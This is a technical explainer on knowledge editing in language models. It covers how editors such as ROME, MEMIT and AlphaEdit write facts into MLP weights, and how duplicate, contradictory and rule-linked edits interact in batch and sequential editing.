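# Conflicting and Logically Linked Knowledge Edits in Language Models

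## How a fact is written into a model's weights

Knowledge editing changes single facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the facts it can state depend on its weights, the numbers set during training. Some of the facts a model learns are wrong, and others go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as British prime minister. Retraining a large model to correct one name is expensive, so researchers have looked for small, targeted changes that make the same correction. Anyone who maintains a model soon has many corrections to make, and these can contradict one another, follow from one another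 or cancel one another out. How they interact depends on what a single edit does to the weights.

Editors represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). An edit replaces only the object, which *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes as (s, r, o → o\*). For example, the edit to make a model state that Jordan plays baseball is (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball → baseball). This example comes from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editor MEMIT. Weight editors such as MEMIT change the model's existing weights. Other methods leave those weights unchanged and keep the new fact in an added module or in the prompt.

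### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

These models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of two blocks to the vector. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (or feed-forward) block works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

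Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the first matrix in a feed-forward block as a set of keys and the second as a set of values. An input activates some keys more than others, and the block's output is the sum of the matching values, weighted by those activations. To test this, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows or passages ending in a time range. In at least about 68% of the examples, a layer combined its values into a top prediction that differed from that of every individual value contributing to it.

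Weight editors use a coarser version of the idea. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editor ROME, treats the whole second matrix, W, as one linear memory. The vector that enters W is the key k, the vector that leaves it is the value v, and a stored association is W k = v. Here a key is an activation that the model computes from each text, not a row of a matrix. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer in these terms, with activations as keys.

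The ROME paper used causal tracing to choose which layer and token to edit. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a factual prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually made the model answer incorrectly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its clean state and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Editors therefore write to the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token.

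### One edit, step by step

The editor first computes a key, the vector used to look up the fact in W. It runs the model on short texts that end in "Michael Jordan", each with a different random beginning, and averages the vectors entering W at the last token of the name. ROME uses 50 beginnings of 2 to 10 tokens. The key doesn't depend on the relation, because the texts contain only a random beginning and the name. Even in the full prompt, "plays the sport of" comes after the name, so it cannot affect the vector at the name's last token. The same key therefore serves for Jordan's sport, birthplace and employer. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) states that keys encode subject and relation together, but ROME and MEMIT compute them from the subject alone.

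Next, the editor freezes all the weights and uses gradient descent to adjust the chosen layer's output vector at the chosen token until "baseball" becomes likely after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", again with several random prefixes. ROME also penalises changes in how the model continues "Michael Jordan is a", which helps preserve its other associations with the subject. The resulting vector is called the value, and the difference between it and the layer's current output is the residual.

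The last step changes it. Suppose K₀ collects the keys of everything the layer already stores and M₀ their values, and suppose training has left W at the least-squares fit between them, so that W K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ. The editor wants a new matrix W + Δ that minimises the squared error over the old pairs and the new pairs (K, M) together. Writing down the condition for that minimum and subtracting the old condition leaves Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K Kᵀ) = (M − W K)Kᵀ, and therefore

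Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

This is the MEMIT update, and its symbols mean the following.

- K holds the keys of the edits, one column each. For the Jordan edit alone it is a single column, k.
- R = M − W K holds the residuals, again one column per edit: how far the layer's present output is from the value that the edit asks for.
- C = K₀K₀ᵀ summarises the keys of existing knowledge. Nobody can list those keys, so the editor estimates C from a sample of text, as the average of k kᵀ times a weight λ. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical λ; a larger one holds the layer closer to its old behaviour. The old values M₀ have dropped out of the formula, which is why a sample of keys is enough.

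A single edit shows what the inverse does. With a = kᵀC⁻¹k, the update reduces to Δ = R(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + a), and the layer's output for Jordan's key moves by the fraction a / (1 + a) of the residual, which is nearly all of it if a is large. For another subject, such as Kobe Bryant, with key k′, the output moves by R times kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (1 + a). The more Bryant's key differs from Jordan's, as measured through C, the less the edit affects Bryant's sport. The formula contains no reference to basketball, baseball or what follows from playing either, and the new object enters only through the numbers in R.

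MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It optimises one target vector at layer 8, then updates the layers in order from layer 3. Layer 3 takes on a sixth of the gap between the current layer 8 vector and the target, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 whatever remains. Since each change alters what the later layers receive, MEMIT recomputes the keys and the gap before every step.

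### How the other editors differ

Fine-tuning runs ordinary gradient descent on the new sentence, often in a single layer, until the model gives the new object. It does not use keys and values, and the plain version does nothing to protect other facts. In the ROME paper's test on GPT-J, fine-tuning reached 100% on the edited prompts, but the share of correct preferences on neighbouring subjects fell from 83.0% to 10.3%.

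MEND (Mitchell et al., ICLR 2022) also starts from the fine-tuning gradient. Before any editing, it trains small auxiliary networks to turn such gradients into weight changes that make the edit hold under rewording without changing unrelated answers. Those networks are fitted to the original model's weights, and *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that they become less effective as edits move the model away from those weights. *PropMEND* (2025) keeps the basic design but revises the training losses.

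ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, writes one fact into one layer. It constrains the layer to return the requested value exactly, whereas MEMIT only minimises the error. For ROME, the denominator in the one-edit formula above is therefore a instead of 1 + a. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods otherwise optimise the same objective, and that MEMIT can solve for a whole batch in closed form because it drops the exactness constraint.

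AlphaEdit (Fang et al., ICLR 2025) keeps MEMIT's set-up but restricts the weight change to directions nearly orthogonal to the keys of existing knowledge, and adds a penalty for disturbing earlier edits. Much current work builds on it. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, Fang et al. report 98.9% efficacy, against 65.7% for MEMIT. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained 99.3% with the released code. They found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, and that the method's advantage was uneven across newer model families.

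### Batch and sequential editing

There are two ways to apply a list of edits to a model. Batch editing puts all the keys into K and all the residuals into R and solves once. Sequential editing applies the edits one at a time, each to the model produced by the previous edit. Many experiments combine the two methods. The AlphaEdit test, for example, applied 2,000 edits in 20 successive batches of 100.

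In a batch, the solver handles all the columns together, and where two keys are similar it computes the best compromise between their residuals. In a sequence, the first edit affects the second only through the updated weights. Within one layer, the second edit's residual is M₂ − (W + Δ₁)K₂, so the first edit matters only to the extent that Δ₁ changes the output for the second edit's keys. The plain formula also leaves C unchanged, so it adds no protection for an inserted fact. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) call this version history-agnostic in *BetaEdit* and contrast it with versions that add the keys of past edits to the protected set.

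How much the choice matters depends on the number of edits. In *CollabEdit*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a related case where several parties each compute an update from the same starting model and a server adds the updates. For 100 sampled edits, they found that the norm of K Kᵀ was about 0.0001% of the norm of C, and concluded that with few edits the sum is close to the joint solution. The small norm alone does not prove this, because the inverse gives most weight to the directions in which C is small. But their experiments are consistent with the conclusion, since the gap between the sum and the joint solution widened as the number of edits grew.

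The difference between batch and sequential editing is clear at scale. The MEMIT paper inserted up to 10,000 facts into GPT-J, in one batch with MEMIT and one after another with ROME. ROME did well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 edits with ROME, the model rated the new object as more likely than the old one in 50.2% of cases, about chance level, compared with 98.9% for MEMIT. Part of that gap is due to the editor rather than to sequential editing, since ROME cannot edit in batches. But MEMIT also seems to do worse in sequence, based on a rough comparison between two different experiments. Its specificity on GPT-J was 63.6% after 2,000 edits in successive batches in the AlphaEdit comparison, and 73.7% after 10,000 edits at once in the MEMIT paper.

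### What the usual scores measure

Researchers judge an edit mainly by three scores, defined below as in CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false edits that came with the ROME paper.

| Score | Example prompt after the Jordan edit | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Michael Jordan plays the sport of | "baseball" is likelier than "basketball" |
| Generalisation | What is Michael Jordan's sport? | "baseball" is likelier than "basketball" |
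| Specificity | What sport does Kobe Bryant play? | "basketball" is likelier than "baseball" |

Each score is the share of prompts passed, averaged over all edits, and papers often combine the three in a harmonic mean. Tests on zsRE, a question-answering benchmark, are stricter because the new object has to be the model's top answer. Liu and colleagues apply that rule to efficacy and generalisation on CounterFact too. A model that gives "baseball" 2%, "basketball" 1% and "golf" 60% passes the looser efficacy test but fails the stricter one. The zsRE specificity test uses a randomly chosen unrelated fact, so it can miss damage to close neighbours, where damage is most likely.

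Many papers add a score called consistency, which measures how closely the vocabulary of the edited model's generated text resembles that of a reference text. The name can mislead, because the score does not measure whether the model's facts agree with each other. It is also the least settled of the scores. For AlphaEdit on LLaMA3-8B, the original paper reports 32.40, but Suresh and Hariharan obtained 3.44 and could not resolve the discrepancy.

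All of these scores test one edit at a time, using questions about that edit or its surroundings. Li and colleagues object that such tests look at samples around "an isolated edit" and miss how edits interact as they accumulate. Even two edits that directly contradict each other can both pass. If a list contains the Jordan edit and a second one that changes his sport from basketball to soccer, the edited model might give "baseball" 40%, "soccer" 30% and "basketball" 10%. Both edits would count as successes because the test compares each new object only with the original one. The stricter rule would fail one of the two, but the result would not show that they conflict.

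The benchmarks rarely contain such a pair. The MEMIT paper defines a valid list as one in which no two edits give the same subject and relation different objects, and Meng and colleagues removed violations from CounterFact before testing. Liu and colleagues likewise exclude conflicting updates from the theorem that supports their method. But a filter on subject and relation catches only open contradictions. If the second edit instead changes Jordan's position from shooting guard to point guard, the pair passes the filter because the relations differ. The model can then answer "baseball" to every question about his sport and "point guard" to every question about his position, keep its answers about Kobe Bryant unchanged, and score 100% on every measure, even though point guards play basketball.

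## Sorting a list of edits by how they interact

The two Jordan edits at the end of the previous section conflict only because of a third fact, that point guards play basketball. Other pairs contradict each other directly, and some compatible pairs still interfere with each other inside the model. No single check catches all of these, so it helps to sort a list by how its edits interact before applying any.

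### Same subject, same relation

Pairs that share a subject and a relation are the easiest to find. If the new object is the same too, the second edit is a duplicate:

e₁ = (s, r, o₁ → o₂) and e₂ = (s, r, o₁ → o₂)

Some test sets contain many exact duplicates. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SetKE*, counted 1,772 among the 1,868 triples of MQuAKE-T and 3,486 among the 9,218 of MQuAKE-CF, presumably because many multi-step questions in these sets rely on the same edit. They found only 11 in 10,000 triples from CounterFact.

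A duplicate edit contradicts nothing, but it affects the result. In a batch, the repeated fact takes up two columns of K, so the solver counts its error twice. In a sequence, each repetition divides the residual by 1 + a, according to the one-edit formula. Zheng and colleagues use this shrinking residual to detect duplicates when several parties keep their edits private and nobody can compare the texts. When they applied the same edits repeatedly, the norm of the residual fell below 0.01 after 12 rounds. A small residual doesn't prove that an edit is a duplicate, because the residual is also small when the model already produced the fact before any edits.

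A coverage edit changes the same fact twice, and the second change starts from the object that the first one installed:

e₁ = (s, r, o₁ → o₂) and e₂ = (s, r, o₂ → o₃)

If one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques and a second changes him from Jacques to Louis, the edits have an order and the model should end with Louis. If the second edit instead restores the original object, Pierre, the pair is a round edit.

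In a simultaneous contradiction, both edits start from the same old object and belong to the same batch:

e₁ = (s, r, o₁ → o₂) and e₂ = (s, r, o₁ → o₃), with o₂ ≠ o₃

Zheng and colleagues define knowledge conflict this way for parties that submit edits in the same round. The list doesn't show which object should take precedence. MEMIT's update uses only the new object and the layer's current output, so the old object is just a record for whoever keeps the list. The same two edits therefore act as a coverage edit when applied one after the other and as a contradiction when applied in one batch.

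Whether two edits with the same subject and relation contradict each other depends on whether the relation allows a single object, like a date of birth, or several, like the languages a person speaks. The Roman Empire lay in both Europe and Asia, so two triples can give it different continents and both be true. Wei and colleagues found 2,242 triples of this form among 27,738 in the ParaRel data set and 315 among 10,000 in CounterFact. They propose editing the whole set of objects at once, (s, r, O → O\*), so that replacing Europe with Africa turns {Europe, Asia} into {Africa, Asia}. Zheng and colleagues illustrate a contradiction with "data migration" and "data transfer" as two uses of a program called fpart, but both answers could well be right.

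### Edits linked by an inverse relation or a rule

Two edits can also change one fact from its two ends. Li and colleagues call this a reverse edit:

e₁ = (s₁, r₁, o₁ → o₂) and e₂ = (o₂, r₂, s₁ → s₂), where r₁ and r₂ are inverse relations

In Li and colleagues' example, the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The first edit implies that Jacques is married to Marie, which conflicts with the second, and they expect the model to keep only the later answer. Marie is then no longer married to Jacques, and no edit gives her another husband. The conflict also depends on marriage allowing only one spouse at a time. "Teacher of" and "pupil of" are inverses too, but a teacher can have several pupils, so adding one doesn't require removing another.

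A composite edit needs a third fact to connect its halves. Li and colleagues write it as

- a tied fact, (s₁, r, s₂), which neither edit changes
- e₁ = (s₁, r₁, o₁ → o₂)
- e₂ = (s₂, r₂, o₂ → o₃)
- a rule, r ∧ r₁ → r₂, meaning that r and r₁ together imply r₂.

For example, e₁ changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and e₂ changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. The tied fact is that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, and the rule is that authors write in the language of their works. Li and colleagues expect the model to answer "German" when asked about *Hamlet*. This answer depends on the convention that the later edit overrides the earlier one and the tied fact remains true. Denying that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* would also be logically consistent, as would giving up the rule, since some authors write in two languages.

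The seriousness of a composite conflict therefore depends on how good the rule is, and some rules in current use are weak. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) includes a rule that gives a person the citizenship of their spouse, so a change to Valerie Hobson's citizenship leads to a test question about her husband's nationality, even though many couples hold different nationalities. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses the rule that a person's mother is the spouse of their father, which fails whenever the father has remarried. Li and colleagues mined candidate rules from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, then chose some by hand. When a check against such rules flags a pair of edits, the pair is worth reviewing but may not be a contradiction.

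ChainEdit also shows how one edit can imply another that is missing from the list. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the method finds the rule that a father's spouse is the child's mother, queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and adds an edit making Mary Alice's mother. This new edit conflicts with any edit already in the list that gives Alice a different mother.

### Logical conflict and key overlap

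All the conflicts so far are logical: given the facts and rules that connect them, the two edits cannot both hold. Another group of papers uses the same word for something inside the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEdit+*, a revision of AlphaEdit, define the conflict between an edit and a set of other facts as the largest absolute cosine between the edit's key and any key in the set. For two edits with keys k and k′, this is

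s = |k·k′| / (‖k‖ ‖k′‖)

The value of s ranges from 0 for perpendicular keys to 1 for keys that point in the same or opposite directions. The formula doesn't include either edit's object. Changing Jordan's sport to baseball overlaps equally with changing his sport to soccer, which contradicts it, and changing his birthplace, which doesn't. "Key overlap" is therefore a better name for s than "conflict".

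*AlphaEdit+* uses a separate term, "inconsistency", for the residual norm ‖v − Wk‖, which measures how far an edit is from the layer's current output. This norm also doesn't measure whether two edits contradict each other. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) uses "knowledge conflict" in yet another sense, for a mismatch between what a model has stored and the information in an edit or a prompt.

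Edits can conflict logically even when their keys overlap little. In the reverse edit about Marie and Jacques, one key comes from "Marie" and the other from "Jacques". The edits about *Hamlet* and Shakespeare also have different subjects. Comparing keys would not reveal either conflict.

Keys can also overlap when edits don't logically conflict. Words after the subject cannot affect its key, so "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's employer is" produce the same key. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) measured this overlap in *MEMIT-Merge* on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, using 100 facts that each have a different relation. They took the keys from whole sentences, so words before the subject could affect them, and averaged the Euclidean distance between keys over all pairs.

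| Sentence form | One subject for all 100 facts | A different subject for each fact |
|---|---|---|
| {subject}'s {relation} is {object} | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| The name of the {relation} of {subject} is {object} | 10.5 | 26.2 |

Putting the relation first moves the keys apart, but they remain much closer than the keys of different people.

The standard test sets show the same separation. Wei and colleagues found no two triples with the same subject and relation in 10,000 from zsRE, so that sample contains no open contradictions. Yet *AlphaEdit+* reports that in 1,000 zsRE edits, the highest overlap between each edit and the earlier ones averaged a cosine of 0.62. The two samples may differ, and the 0.62 is hard to interpret on its own because, as the previous section showed, the effect of one edit on another subject depends on kᵀC⁻¹k′, which discounts directions common to most keys. Two unrelated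 names can have a fairly high cosine from such a direction and still interfere little.

Some pairs have both problems. For example, the edits that change Jordan's sport to baseball and his position to point guard conflict through a rule, and they share a key because they have the same subject.

### Several facts about one subject

The most common overlap between compatible edits comes from changing different attributes of one subject:

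e₁ = (s, r₁, o₁ → o₂) and e₂ = (s, r₂, o₃ → o₄), with r₁ ≠ r₂

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a basketball player called James, who moves from the Lakers to the Warriors and changes his citizenship from the USA to England. Anyone updating a model's information about him would want both edits to hold.

CounterFact can hardly test this because it averages only 1.1 edits per subject. Duan and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, S2RKE, from the knowledge base YAGO. It has 22,064 edits covering 43 relations and 4,503 subjects, which include people, organisations, buildings and places. Each subject has 3 to 13 edits, with an average of 4.9.

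The researchers tested fine-tuning, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, PMET and KN on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. The first four editors appeared in the previous section. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that also takes attention outputs into account when computing the value, and KN changes individual neurons that it associates with a fact. For each editor, the researchers compared a list of edits to one subject with an equally long list in which each edit had a different subject, and repeated each test 30 times with different edits. They measured the difference between the two lists in the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

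ROME, MEMIT and PMET scored substantially worse when all the edits concerned one subject. The other three showed little difference, but they were weaker editors in general, so their scores had less room to fall. In an earlier trial with MEMIT on GPT-J, efficacy and generalisation fell as the number of edits per subject rose from one to three, with the total held constant, while specificity and general fluency stayed about the same. Testing only for harm to other facts would therefore miss the damage to the edits themselves.

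To find out whether later edits were responsible, Duan and colleagues scored only the first edit in a sequence. The last edit concerned either the same subject as the first or a different one. The first edit scored "much lower" when the subject was the same, an effect they call related knowledge perturbation. They plot the sizes of these drops but don't tabulate them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its magnitude.

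They attribute this to the editors relying too heavily on the subject. When two edits share a key, the later one changes the layer's output for the same vector that the earlier one used. To check this, they used MEMIT to make pairs of edits to GPT-J and compared the cosine similarity of the two keys with the success of the first edit. When the edits shared a subject, the cosine similarity approached 1 and the first edit succeeded significantly less often, whether the edits were made in sequence or in a batch.

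In that check, the pairs with similar keys were also the pairs about the same subject, so facts about one person may interfere for some other reason. Dong and colleagues come closer to separating these explanations. They compared batches with average key distances of about 0, 10 and 25, and success rose with distance. The middle distance corresponds to the sentences about one subject that put the relation first, so moving the keys apart seems to help even when the subject stays the same. But the wording also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

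In their main experiment, they gave MEMIT a batch of 100 facts about "John Smith", then the same relations and objects spread over 100 different names. On GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded with 27% of the edits in the first case and 100% in the second. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it succeeded with 38% and 99%. Fine-tuning, which uses no keys, did slightly better on GPT-J with one subject than with many (52% against 47%). This supports the view that MEMIT's failures come from the keys rather than from some special difficulty in the facts about John Smith.

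A hundred edits to one person is an extreme case, but Dong and colleagues saw a sharp drop with only two in a batch. Recent papers still report the problem. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) describes "severe conflicts" when editors change several relations of one subject, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) lists such edits among the field's unsolved problems.

### Six edits about one family

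Suppose a model states that Anna is married to Ben, and that Clara is their daughter and lives in Lyon. Someone has collected six edits:

1. (Anna, husband, Ben → David)
2. (David, wife, Anna → Fiona)
3. (Clara, father, Ben → George)
4. (Clara, home city, Lyon → Paris)
5. (Clara, home city, Lyon → Paris)
6. (Clara, home city, Paris → Nice)

Six edits make fifteen pairs, and eight of these interact. The table shows one pair of each kind. The pair of edits 4 and 6 appears twice because its kind depends on how the edits are applied.

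| Edits | Class | Can both hold? | Keys | Check that finds the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Duplicate | Yes | Same | Matching s and r, with equal new objects |
| 4, then 6 | Coverage edit | No, the later one should win | Same | Matching s and r |
| 4 and 6 in one batch | Simultaneous contradiction | No | Same | Matching s and r |
| 1 and 2 | Reverse edit | No | Different | Table of inverse relations |
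| 1 and 3 | Composite edit | No, given the rule and the tied fact | Different | Rule base |
| 3 and 4 | Different attributes of one subject | Yes | Same | Key similarity |

The composite pair uses the rule that the husband of a person's mother is that person's father. This rule appears in ConflictEdit, the set of conflicting pairs that Li and colleagues built. The tied fact is that Clara's mother is Anna. Edit 1 makes David Anna's husband, so the rule makes him Clara's father, but edit 3 makes George her father. David could be Clara's stepfather, so a person should decide whether this is a real contradiction.

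Key similarity alone would sort this list badly. All six pairs among edits 3 to 6 have the maximum overlap, so it does not distinguish the harmless duplicate from the contradiction about Clara's home. It also misses both pairs that involve Anna's marriage. Comparing subject names would find the same six pairs with less computation, but measuring the keys can also reveal overlap between different subjects. For example, if the list gave full names, "Anna Martin" and "Clara Martin" would end in the same token, and their keys might be closer than those of people with different surnames.

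Neither method handles aliases well. If one edit uses "Anna" and another uses "Mrs Martin" for the same person, the names don't match and the keys come from different last tokens. Replacing names with fixed identifiers, such as Wikidata's, solves this for the first three checks.

The list may need sorting more than once, because resolving one pair of edits can change how another pair interacts. If edit 2 overrides edit 1, David is no longer Anna's husband, so the rule no longer makes him Clara's father and edit 1 no longer conflicts with edit 3. The interactions also depend on the rule used. Under ChainEdit's rule, edit 3 would trigger a search for George's wife and make her Clara's mother, overwriting the tied fact that connected edits 1 and 3. A rule base therefore has to record which facts should stay fixed as well as which follow from others.

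## Two edits to the same fact

The list about Anna's family contains one edit that changes Clara's home city from Lyon to Paris and another that changes it from Paris to Nice. The list's owner presumably wants the model to answer "Nice", but whether it does depends on how the editor applies the two edits. MEMIT roughly averages the two cities' value vectors if it applies both edits in one batch, but if it applies them in sequence, it moves the layer's output most of the way to the value vector of whichever city comes last.

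### One key and two values

Both edits have the subject Clara, so they share a key, k. Suppose the layer currently returns y for that key, the value for Paris is v₁ and the value for Nice is v₂. The residuals are then r₁ = v₁ − y and r₂ = v₂ − y. In a batch, both columns of K equal k, so K Kᵀ = 2kkᵀ and R Kᵀ = (r₁ + r₂)kᵀ. The MEMIT update becomes

Δ = (r₁ + r₂)kᵀ(C + 2kkᵀ)⁻¹

The output for Clara's key changes by Δk. With a = kᵀC⁻¹k, as before, the standard formula for inverting a matrix plus a rank-one term gives kᵀ(C + 2kkᵀ)⁻¹k = a / (1 + 2a), and therefore

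Δk = (r₁ + r₂) · a / (1 + 2a)

If a is large, the fraction is close to one half, so the output is close to (v₁ + v₂)/2, the midpoint of the two targets. A matrix can return only one vector for each key, and the midpoint has the smallest total squared error. The C term pulls the result slightly back towards y.

In a sequence, the Paris edit moves the output by a / (1 + a) of its residual. The Nice edit then starts from the new output and removes the same fraction of the residual that it finds there, because the plain formula leaves C unchanged. The final output is a weighted average of three vectors:

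- v₂ (Nice) with weight a / (1 + a)
- v₁ (Paris) with weight a / (1 + a)²
- y (the original output) with weight 1 / (1 + a)².

The later target therefore has 1 + a times the weight of the earlier one.

Let the output be a single number that starts at 0, with a target of +1 for Paris and −1 for Nice, and let a = 10. In a batch, the residuals +1 and −1 cancel, so the output stays at 0. In a sequence, the Paris edit moves the output to 0.91, which leaves a residual of −1.91 for the Nice edit. The Nice edit then moves the output by ten elevenths of that residual, to −0.83. The Nice edit alone would have moved the output to −0.91. The table repeats the calculation for other values of a.

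| a | Both in one batch | Paris, then Nice | Nice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.83 | −0.91 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.98 | −0.99 |

When a is small, a single edit has little effect and the order of two edits hardly matters. When a is large, the later edit almost erases the earlier one.

The family list also contains the Paris edit twice by accident. If all three edits about Clara's home go into one batch, the change is (2r₁ + r₂) · a / (1 + 3a), which is +0.32 for a = 10. The duplicate makes the Paris edit count twice, which moves the output away from the city the owner wants.

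This derivation doesn't use the relation, so it also applies to compatible edits about one subject. When n edits share a key, the output moves by their average residual times na / (1 + na). This fits Dong and colleagues' finding, described in the previous section, that MEMIT's success rate fell below 50% once a batch held ten edits about one subject.

The derivation covers a single layer, whereas MEMIT edits several and recomputes the gap before each one, so the full editor should get closer to its target than a single layer does. The derivation also uses the same value vector for Nice in a batch and a sequence. The two vectors are not quite the same, because in a sequence the editor optimises the vector on a model that may already answer "Paris". For ROME, the fraction a / (1 + a) becomes exactly 1, so a second edit takes the layer's output all the way to its own target. In a batch, no weight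 matrix could satisfy two such exact constraints on one key.

### Why the midpoint may give neither answer

Later layers transform the edited layer's output, and the model then scores every token in its vocabulary. The midpoint of two value vectors is not a vector for "Paris or Nice", because a third answer can score highest even in the simplest case, where the scores depend linearly on the output. Suppose the scores are as follows:

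| Output vector | Paris | Nice | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| v₂ | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Midpoint | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Each value vector produces its own city, but at the midpoint the model answers "Lyon", the old object that both edits should have replaced. Real models apply several non-linear layers after the edited one, which makes the result even harder to predict. Gradient descent optimizes v₁ to produce "Paris" and v₂ to produce "Nice", but the vector between them is never tested. Geva and colleagues saw something comparable in an unedited model, where a layer's top prediction usually differed from the top prediction of every value vector in its sum.

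The midpoint can also make both objects likely. In the fpart example from Zheng and colleagues, the model assigned high probability to both "data migration" and "data transfer" after the two edits.

### Contradictory edits in one batch

Zheng and colleagues tested such contradictions on a larger scale. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to write a conflicting version of each edit in CounterFact, asking it to replace the new object with a similar but incorrect one. For example, Danielle Darrieux was a native French speaker. The CounterFact edit changes her mother tongue to English, and the conflicting edit changes it to Spanish.

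They then sampled 5,000 edits and applied them with MEMIT, once alone and once together with the 5,000 edits that contradict them. The edits came from several parties, and a server merged their updates. Sugawara and Okada (2026) prove in *FedAlphaEdit* that this merge equals a single MEMIT batch containing everyone's edits if all parties compute their keys from the same state of the model. That condition holds only approximately when MEMIT edits several layers. Contradictory edits from two parties should therefore average much as they do in a single batch.

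The table shows the scores for the original 5,000 edits under the looser rule (the new object is more likely than the old one) and the stricter rule (the new object is the top answer).

| Score (%) | GPT-J, edits alone | GPT-J, with rivals | GPT-2 XL, edits alone | GPT-2 XL, with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy, looser | 99.2 | 91.2 | 89.6 | 78.2 |
| Efficacy, stricter | 92.0 | 48.8 | 58.3 | 24.3 |
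| Generalisation, looser | 96.3 | 85.4 | 81.1 | 69.9 |
| Generalisation, stricter | 69.2 | 27.8 | 38.9 | 16.0 |
| Specificity, looser | 57.1 | 60.6 | 64.9 | 63.8 |

When the rival edits were added to GPT-J, the original edits lost almost half of their top answers, but the looser efficacy score, which ignores the rivals, fell by only 8 points. A user who relies on that score could easily miss the conflict. Specificity hardly changed. The larger number of edits probably explains little of the damage, since MEMIT reached 98.9% on the looser score after 10,000 compatible edits to GPT-J.

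Zheng and colleagues scored only the original edits, so their results don't show what the model answered when an original edit failed. If the rival edits succeeded as often as the originals, one of the two new objects was the top answer for about 98% of the prompts on GPT-J but only 49% on GPT-2 XL. Other answers would then be common on GPT-2 XL, but even without rivals, MEMIT failed to make the new object the top answer in 42% of cases on that model.

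A second experiment used 1,000 pairs of conflicting edits from a different data set. In each pair, Zheng and colleagues designated one object as the target, which the model should keep. After both edits, the model gave the target in 37% of cases. On average, the target's probability was 18.1 points lower than the rival's. This difference would have been close to zero if the two objects had been evenly matched, so something about the rivals gave them an advantage. The objects written by GPT-3.5-turbo may have been easier for the model to produce, but the experiment didn't test this.

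Zheng and colleagues also tested a two-stage remedy. In the first stage, the parties report edits that have performed poorly, and the server picks one request from each conflicting pair by a fixed rule, such as first come, first served. In the second, the party that made the chosen request resubmits it with related facts that support the edit. The model then gave the target in 77.6% of cases, up from 37%, and the average probability difference rose from −18.1 to +17.6 points. In the fpart example, the probability of "data migration" rose slightly and that of "data transfer" fell to zero.

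The derivation suggests one reason the related facts might help. If they have the same subject, they share its key, and each adds a column whose value may favour the target. But Zheng and colleagues report no comparison in which the server only removed the rival edit and left the target edit unchanged, so the gain could come mostly from choosing one request rather than from adding the supporting facts.

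The first stage also depends on the parties noticing that an edit has failed. In the experiment with 5,000 edits, a party that used the looser efficacy test on GPT-J would have seen 91% of its edits pass. Using the stricter test, or reading the model's answers directly, would have revealed far more of the conflicts.

### In what sense the result is arbitrary

When a batch contains two contradictory edits, the formula determines the answer completely from the key, the matrix C, the two value vectors and the rest of the model. The result is arbitrary because none of these inputs depends on which edit the user prefers. The formula doesn't include the edits' dates or the reliability of their sources. The order of the edits has no effect either, because swapping the columns of K and R leaves R Kᵀ and K Kᵀ unchanged. Putting the preferred edit last therefore works when the edits are applied in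 sequence, but not in a batch.

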